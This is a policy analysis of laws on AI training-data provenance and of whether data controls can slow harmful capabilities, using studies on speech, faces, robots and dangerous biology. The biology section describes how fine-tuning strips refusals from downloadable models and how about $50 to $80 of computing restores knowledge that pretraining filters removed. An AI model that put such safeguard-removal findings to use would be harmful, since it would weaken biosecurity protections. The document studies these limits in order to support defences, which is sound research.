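Article 10 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess asylum claims or identify people from a distance. Under Article 10(2)(b), developers of these systems must manage their training data with attention to how it was collected, where it came from and, for personal data, "the original purpose of the data collection".

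The article does not require the old and new purposes to match. A developer that trained police cameras on selfies could truthfully record their original purpose as "face login". A data protection regulator could inspect the developer's technical files and find strong evidence there of an incompatible use, but contributors may not see those files. The duty was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it until December 2027 at the latest for most of them.

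Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027. Under the Commission's template, developers list large public datasets and the main websites they copied from. They name private datasets from other companies only if the datasets are publicly known, and otherwise give a general description. An unpublished selfie or speech collection from a platform would normally need only the description.

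The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same speech recogniser to banks and armies must comply for its sales to banks, but one that sells only to armies does not have to produce any record. Neither article would therefore help contributors in Ismail's position.

### California's law and the xAI lawsuit

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, pictures, sound or video) to publish a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary must cover the datasets' "sources or owners", whether the developer bought or licensed them, when the data was collected and whether it includes personal information. The summary could therefore name a platform that owns a dataset. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models released since 2022. PPC Land's *Court denies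 xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* lists three exemptions, including one for models developed solely for military or national security purposes and available only to federal bodies.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued the state in December 2025. It argued that datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint. It also argued that the law compels speech and is too vague. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that an appeals court heard xAI on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from an advocacy group that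 supports the law, says that Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply.

California's attorney general told the appeals court that the summaries help consumers decide whether to use a model, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state makes this argument because American courts give governments more freedom to regulate commercial speech than other speech. Its defence presents the law as serving consumers, but a customer choosing a chatbot needs much less detail than a contributor looking for one recording. Popular AI notes that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works. An artist might find a dataset's name and collection dates but still have to find out whether it contained their drawings.

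### The American rule on where data may go

A US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 forbids American companies to sell large amounts of sensitive data about Americans to buyers in, or controlled from, six countries, including China and Russia. For biometric identifiers, such as face images and voiceprints, the ban starts at 1,000 people. The rule applies even if names are removed. When a company sells such data to any other foreign buyer, the contract must forbid resale to those countries, and the seller must report any violations it learns of.

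This rule covers buyers after the first, which most rules on data do not. But its aim is national security, so it protects Americans' data and not that of a Filipino who sold passport photos for $7. Contributors do not learn where their data went, and an American company may still sell it to the American military. The rule's definition of biometric identifiers refers to face images enrolled in a recognition system, so a seller might argue that raw selfies do not count.

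One of the rule's examples forbids giving such buyers access to a chatbot that can reproduce the sensitive records it was trained on. A face-matching model that cannot reproduce its training photographs could presumably still be sold to them.

### Selfies under each rule

The four rules give very different results for a platform's most typical product, a collection of selfies that a developer uses for face matching.

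| Rule | Does it cover face matching trained on paid selfies? | Who gets the information? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Yes, if the system identifies passers-by; usually no, if it only confirms that a user is who they claim to be | Regulators |
| AI Act, Article 53 | No, because it is not a general-purpose model | The public |
| AB 2013 | No, because the system does not generate anything | The public |
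| Justice Department rule | Only the sale of the selfies, if it involves at least 1,000 Americans and a buyer tied to one of the six countries | The Justice Department |

Both rules that inform the public are about chatbots and generators, and neither covers the kind of system that NTechLab supplied to Moscow.

### What developers disclose in practice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, not how well they behave. The average rose between the first edition in 2023 and the second in 2024, when 14 companies submitted reports on themselves. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added questions about how developers acquire data, and the average fell from 58 to 40. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

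Some of the fall is due to harder questions and newly included companies. Even so, a contributor has little reason to expect a leading developer to name the platforms it buys from, especially since Amazon, Google and Meta refused to tell SOMO which annotation services they used.

### What tracing can do about the five causes

Tracing helps most with resale, because a platform can put a different code in each buyer's copy and find out which buyer passed the data on. This doesn't require the buyers' cooperation, but so far the evidence covers only systems that generate images or audio.

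If the client keeps the use secret, a public summary might reveal it, but only after the work is done and only if the summary names the platform or the dataset. If nobody has decided on a use yet, tracing can at best show what was decided later. Tracing cannot make a platform find out the use before it recruits people. Article 10 may help indirectly, because a developer that must record the original purpose of its data will ask the platform for it, and the platform will need to have written one down.

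Only a commitment by the developer can reliably establish whether a model trained on a particular person's data, and none of these laws requires one. A simpler measure would cover most paid contributors. Platforms know which people are in each dataset, and developers know which datasets went into each model. If developers published the datasets' identification codes, platforms could match them to contributors and notify each one, without anyone testing the model.

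## Whether controls on data slow harmful capabilities

Some supporters of rules on data hope the rules will keep developers from getting the data they need to build harmful systems, as well as leave contributors better informed. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (2023) calls data governance "a key lever" over generative models, because good data is a bottleneck in training them. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) adds that laws aimed at the largest models overlook small ones, which can perform as well with the right data.

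### From a rule to a missing capability

The hope depends on a chain of events. A rule binds the people and companies that supply data, so a developer loses access to it, finds no substitute, and cannot give its system the capability. The chain holds only under four conditions:

1. The data is scarce, so few suppliers have it or could produce it.
2. The developer cannot replace it with data scraped from the web, synthetic data (recordings or pictures that software generates) or the output of another model.
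3. The rule reaches the developer, who cannot simply buy the data in another country.
4. Nobody has already published a finished model with the capability, since people could download that model and would need little or no data of their own.

A rule that doesn't stop a developer may still slow it by making the work more expensive. For example, if a rule blocks a company from buying a $50,000 speech collection, the company could commission the same recordings abroad for $70,000, or generate synthetic speech for $10,000 and end up with a less accurate product. If it can accept the errors, the rule only reduces the product's accuracy. If it can't, it pays $20,000 more for the recordings abroad, and it goes without the capability only if those are unavailable too.

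Data is generally hard to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rates data and computing power on how easily an authority can detect them, deny them to somebody and measure them, and on how few companies supply them. Computing power scores high on all four, while data scores low on detection and concentration of supply and medium on the other two. A million selfies fit on a portable disk, which is much harder to detect than a large data centre. Even *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), which argues that governments should regulate data before models, concedes that data is easy to copy and increasingly easy to synthesise. Some kinds of data are much rarer, though, so controls on data may slow some harmful capabilities more than others.

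### Voice and face cloning

Controls on data can do very little about voice and face cloning. Anyone can already download models that clone a voice or face from a small sample, and such samples are often online. People would still have these models on their computers even if every platform stopped collecting voices.

Controls on data would be hard to make effective even for languages without a good speech generator. Efik, a Nigerian language, has 1.5 million native speakers, but *Towards Digital Preservation of Efik* (2026) reports that public recordings often contained music or background noise, and that many came without consent for this use. The researchers therefore recorded one native speaker reading from novels, folktales and schoolbooks for about three hours. Because one willing person could supply suitable recordings in a few days, a rule would have to deter every Efik speaker to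 have any effect.

### Speech recognition in rare languages

The refugees who transcribed Somali for Appen had some power as a group, because the client would have struggled to replace them if most had refused military work.

Somali speech recordings are much easier to get now. Muchai, Chege and colleagues (2026), in *How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages*, list 341.9 hours of them in a public Kenyan collection. They also tested how much speech a developer needs by further training existing models on six African languages and measuring their character error rates. The error rate of Meta's MMS fell only 0.7 percentage points between 150 and 450 hours. Microsoft's Phi-4 kept improving on five of the languages up to 300 hours but got worse on Swahili, so its overall change could be chance. Muchai and colleagues suggest aiming for 150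 to 200 hours with models like MMS, about half of what the Somali collection holds.

Developers may not need to train a model. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of free models from Meta that recognise speech in more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which no system had covered before. One of the models can transcribe a language it was not trained on if the user supplies a few recordings with transcripts, though less accurately than a fully trained system. Meta also published transcribed speech in more than 300 languages, averaging 10 hours per language.

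Contributors may still have some power over the recognition of specialised speech. Muchai and colleagues added 38 hours of speech about farming to 200 hours of general speech in Kikuyu, another Kenyan language. Phi-4's error rate on farming recordings fell by up to 83 per cent. On farming speech from a different source, Whisper's error rate fell by up to 70 per cent, while MMS's rose sharply. An intelligence agency has a similar problem if its recogniser was trained on clear speech and it wants to transcribe calls on bad phone lines. It already has the intercepted calls, so it mainly needs people to transcribe them. Transcribers like Ismail may therefore have more power today than people who record new sentences.

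Synthetic speech reduces the need for real recordings. In *When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have* (2026), a speech recogniser trained further on 25 hours of synthetic speech got 22.1 per cent of words wrong. Adding one hour of real speech cut this to 16.8 per cent, and adding five hours cut it to 14.6 per cent. With one hour of real speech, increasing the synthetic speech to 54 hours raised the error rate to 20.3 per cent. Real speech still matters, but a few people could record five hours of it in a day. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026) cites research in which synthetic African speech cost less than 1 per cent as much as real recordings.

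Archives can also substitute for paid data collection. *Kunnafonidilaw ka Cadeau* (2025), a collection of speech in Bambara, a major language of Mali, uses radio and television archives, which allowed it to be published under an open licence. The people who spoke on those programmes probably did not know they were supplying training data, so reducing paid collection can increase the use of data from people who were unaware of its purpose.

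### Faces from under-represented groups

Toloka's Russian clients may have paid for selfies of non-white people because standard face datasets contained few of them. According to *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (2025), one such dataset, CASIA-WebFace, is 84.5 per cent Caucasian, 11.3 per cent African, 2.6 per cent Asian and 1.6 per cent Indian.

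Synthetic faces can now make up for some missing photographs. *SynthFaces* (2026) presents a demographically balanced set of generated people, and models trained with it perform more equally across groups. But the generators learned from real photographs and may depict people from underrepresented groups less well. The evidence that synthetic faces help is weaker for small, blurred faces like those in street camera footage. In *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026), synthetic training images raised average accuracy but did not consistently narrow the gap between ethnic groups, and the software remained least accurate on African faces.

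*Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) points out that developers can train face recognition systems without real faces but still test them on real ones. Testing needs far fewer pictures than training, and public test sets exist. Paid selfies are therefore still useful to a surveillance company, but it could probably manage without them.

Withholding these selfies could also backfire. A police force may keep using software that is bad at recognising African faces, in which case the rule would make surveillance less accurate without reducing it, and officers would stop more of the wrong people.

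### Dangerous biology

The best evidence that withholding training data can keep a model from gaining a capability comes from biology. Developers who let people download their models worry that a model with enough knowledge of viruses could help somebody make a weapon. They can train the model to refuse dangerous questions, but anyone who downloads it can undo this by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model continues to lack dangerous knowledge if the material is left out of its training data.

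They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One model saw everything. For the others, the researchers filtered the text in up to two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". About 92 per cent of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in.
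2. In the gentler version, a small model then checked the remaining documents in the last part of the training data and let the harmless ones back in. The strict version skipped this check and removed them all.

Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training. The researchers then tested the models on public questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer got 46 per cent of the original multiple-choice questions right, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a harder test, where a model had to judge each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more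 than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

Filtering training data affects only what a model remembers. When researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well, and no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. Filtering seems to work better against specific knowledge than against bad behaviour, since studies that removed toxic text had mixed results. The tests used medium-sized models and factual questions, so they do not measure whether anyone could make a weapon.

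Ten thousand steps is also not much training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of one such attack at about $50. Suitable data may cost much more. The documents and questions that O'Brien and colleagues used had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would require rarer expertise. A rule on data makes most sense when the data costs much more than the computing, but that cost gives no protection once a copy is on the web.

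Maiwald and colleagues trained models of protein sequences with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, leaving out proteins from viruses, whose sequences are public. At predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, filtered models improved with size only 36 per cent as much as unfiltered ones, compared with 99 per cent for other proteins. But further training on the removed sequences restored the largest model's lost performance for less than $80 of computing, not counting the work of finding and preparing the sequences. One result favours controls on data, because models that had not seen a family of viruses did not learn to predict its proteins from other families.

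Other methods may make the gap harder to fill. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, suppressed medical knowledge while training a billion-parameter model. Restoring it then took more than 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. If an attack costs $50, a twentyfold increase would bring it to only about $1,000, though the experiments used different models and measures.

Filters are also improving, though filtering huge collections is expensive and prone to errors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) remove individual tokens, so a harmless document need not be discarded because of one sentence. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) confines the unwanted knowledge to particular parameters, which the developer can delete. This method handles mislabelled documents better.

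### Security levels for biological data

Filtering by one developer achieves little if others can download the data it left out. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling the most dangerous new data at its source through five "biosecurity data levels". More than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), and a version appeared in *Science*.

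| Level | Data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is most biological data | Open |
| 1 | General sequences and structures from viruses that infect animals, plants and similar organisms | Managed, with a log of who uses the data |
| 2 | Traits such as the ability to jump between species, for viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Only for people with a verified identity |
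| 3 | Traits such as how easily a virus spreads, for viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Variants that spread more easily or cause worse disease than known viruses | Screening beforehand |

At levels 3 and 4, researchers would send their programs to a secure computer system that holds the data, and only checked results could leave. An independent board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as laboratories with government grants.

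The proposal covers only newly created data, because nobody can recall sequences that people have already copied. Jassi Pannu, one of its designers, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access but "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet". The rule could cover much of the supply, since PodRocket's *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* reports that the United States produces most of the high-level data.

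The weakest assumption behind these controls is that a model needs data closely matching a dangerous ability to acquire it. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict how well viruses will do from genetic sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels protect. If larger models can infer those measurements from public sequences, the levels will protect the wrong data. The results for protein models suggest that this has not happened yet, at least across virus families.

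Biology meets the four conditions better than the other cases, but it is also the least like paid data work. Its data comes from trained scientists who generally know what their measurements describe. A rule that works because a handful of laboratories produce the data may not work when millions of people contribute it from their phones.

### Robots trained on filmed chores

Footage of people doing chores may be the scarcest thing that ordinary contributors now sell. About 4,000 contributors in 71 countries produce more than 160,000 hours of video a month for the data company micro1, according to Humanoid Guide's *Human video data emerges as key to training humanoid robots*. Company executives estimate that robots may need billions of hours. At micro1's rate, one billion hours would take more than 500 years. In a CNN report excerpted by Hisparob, Arian Sadeghi of micro1 says movements differ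 in "basically every single environment", so footage of kitchens cannot fully replace footage of hospitals.

OpenDriveLab's *EgoHumanoid* reports that combining first-person human video with a small amount of robot data improved a humanoid robot's ability to handle new situations by 51 per cent.

This gives contributors power as a group, but not individually. Each of micro1's contributors supplies about 40 hours a month, or one hour in every 4,000. If one country restricted the work, micro1 could film in the other 70. Footage from poorer countries is already cheaper, so a restriction in the United States might save a company money. Free alternatives are also appearing. *Open-AoE* releases first-person videos along with software for processing them, and other researchers are extracting hand movements from video on the web. If these alternatives work as well as paid footage, the scarcity will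 end.

It's also unclear what a rule on data should prevent. A robot that can open doors and carry boxes could work in a nursing home or for an army, and no selection of kitchen videos would teach it one job without the other. Even a robot with no dangerous uses could take the Bengaluru vendors' work.

### How the four capabilities meet the conditions

A "yes" in the table means that the condition holds, which favours controls on data.

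| Capability | Is the data scarce? | Is it hard to replace? | Can a rule reach the developer? | Is the capability missing from public models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice and face cloning | No | No | Rarely, since individuals can do it at home | No |
| Speech in rare languages and faces from neglected groups | Less than it was | Partly, since real data still improves results | Partly, but military buyers are often exempt | Mostly no |
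| Dangerous biology | Yes for new laboratory data, no for published sequences | Mostly yes so far | Possibly, if other countries join the United States | Partly, since people can restore it if they have the data |
| Robots that do chores | Yes for now | Unclear | Hardly, since companies can film elsewhere | Mostly yes, since a general household robot is still a goal |

### What controls cost

Rules on data can burden small developers more than large ones. If legal advice and record-keeping cost $200,000 per collection, they add $20 per picture to a collection of 10,000 but only 67 cents per picture to a collection of 300,000. Large companies also have data and models from before the rules, so the rules may protect them from new competitors. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a similar problem in biology, where small laboratories cannot afford a secure system with enough computing power for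 AI. They want public money to build shared systems.

Access committees are also slow. American committees that control genetic data can take months to decide, and some scientists find their decisions arbitrary and almost impossible to appeal. Delay is most dangerous in an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) supports tiered controls in principle but questions how the proposed levels would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on a pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, but somebody would have to recognise the outbreak and lift the restrictions very quickly.

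Speakers of rare languages have the most to lose from limits on speech collection, because English speakers already have working products. Keren and colleagues argue that leaving a language out is also a choice with consequences. Without speech recognition, its speakers lack dictation and subtitles, nobody can search its oral archives, and younger people may turn to a language with better tools. A rule that made it harder to record Somali might hinder a Somali clinic much more than an army.

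Restrictions in one country may also move the work to a country with looser rules, where contributors have fewer rights. Biological data can move just as easily, so Bloomfield and colleagues think their scheme will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules.

### Replies to the objections

Supporters can answer some of these objections by keeping the rules narrow. The proposed biological levels leave most data unrestricted, so a historian recording Somali folktales or a student with a set of bird genomes would be unaffected. Controls can also be worthwhile if they only delay a capability. For example, a control on new virus data would do some good if it gave governments two more years to improve vaccines and the screening of DNA orders.

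This reply is weaker for ordinary contributors' data. It isn't obvious how anyone could use a two-year delay in a Somali speech recogniser to prepare, and public models have probably made such a delay impossible anyway.

A better defence of rules for ordinary contributors is that people have an interest in knowing what they are working on, even when their refusal would not slow a harmful capability. If Appen had told its transcribers that it sold to military agencies, the military might have got its transcripts just as quickly, but Ismail could have decided whether to help. Provenance records can also help establish who is responsible. Bloomfield and colleagues want signed logs of who used sensitive data and when, partly so that investigators can work out what happened after a misuse. A log for a face collection could show which company sold it for street cameras, even if other companies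 could have supplied the same faces.

Blocking a capability means withholding data from some buyers, which harms small developers and neglected languages. Fairness and accountability require different rules, such as telling contributors the category of use and keeping a record of sales. These would be much less burdensome and wouldn't deprive developers of data. They would still burden small collectors, but lawmakers could exempt or help them without worrying that this would allow someone to build a dangerous system.

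Contributors whose data is still scarce could also bargain for more than information. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* suggests giving people who supply human feedback an ownership stake or a say in how developers run the model. People now filming chores are in a good position to ask for something similar, if they ask before handing over the footage.
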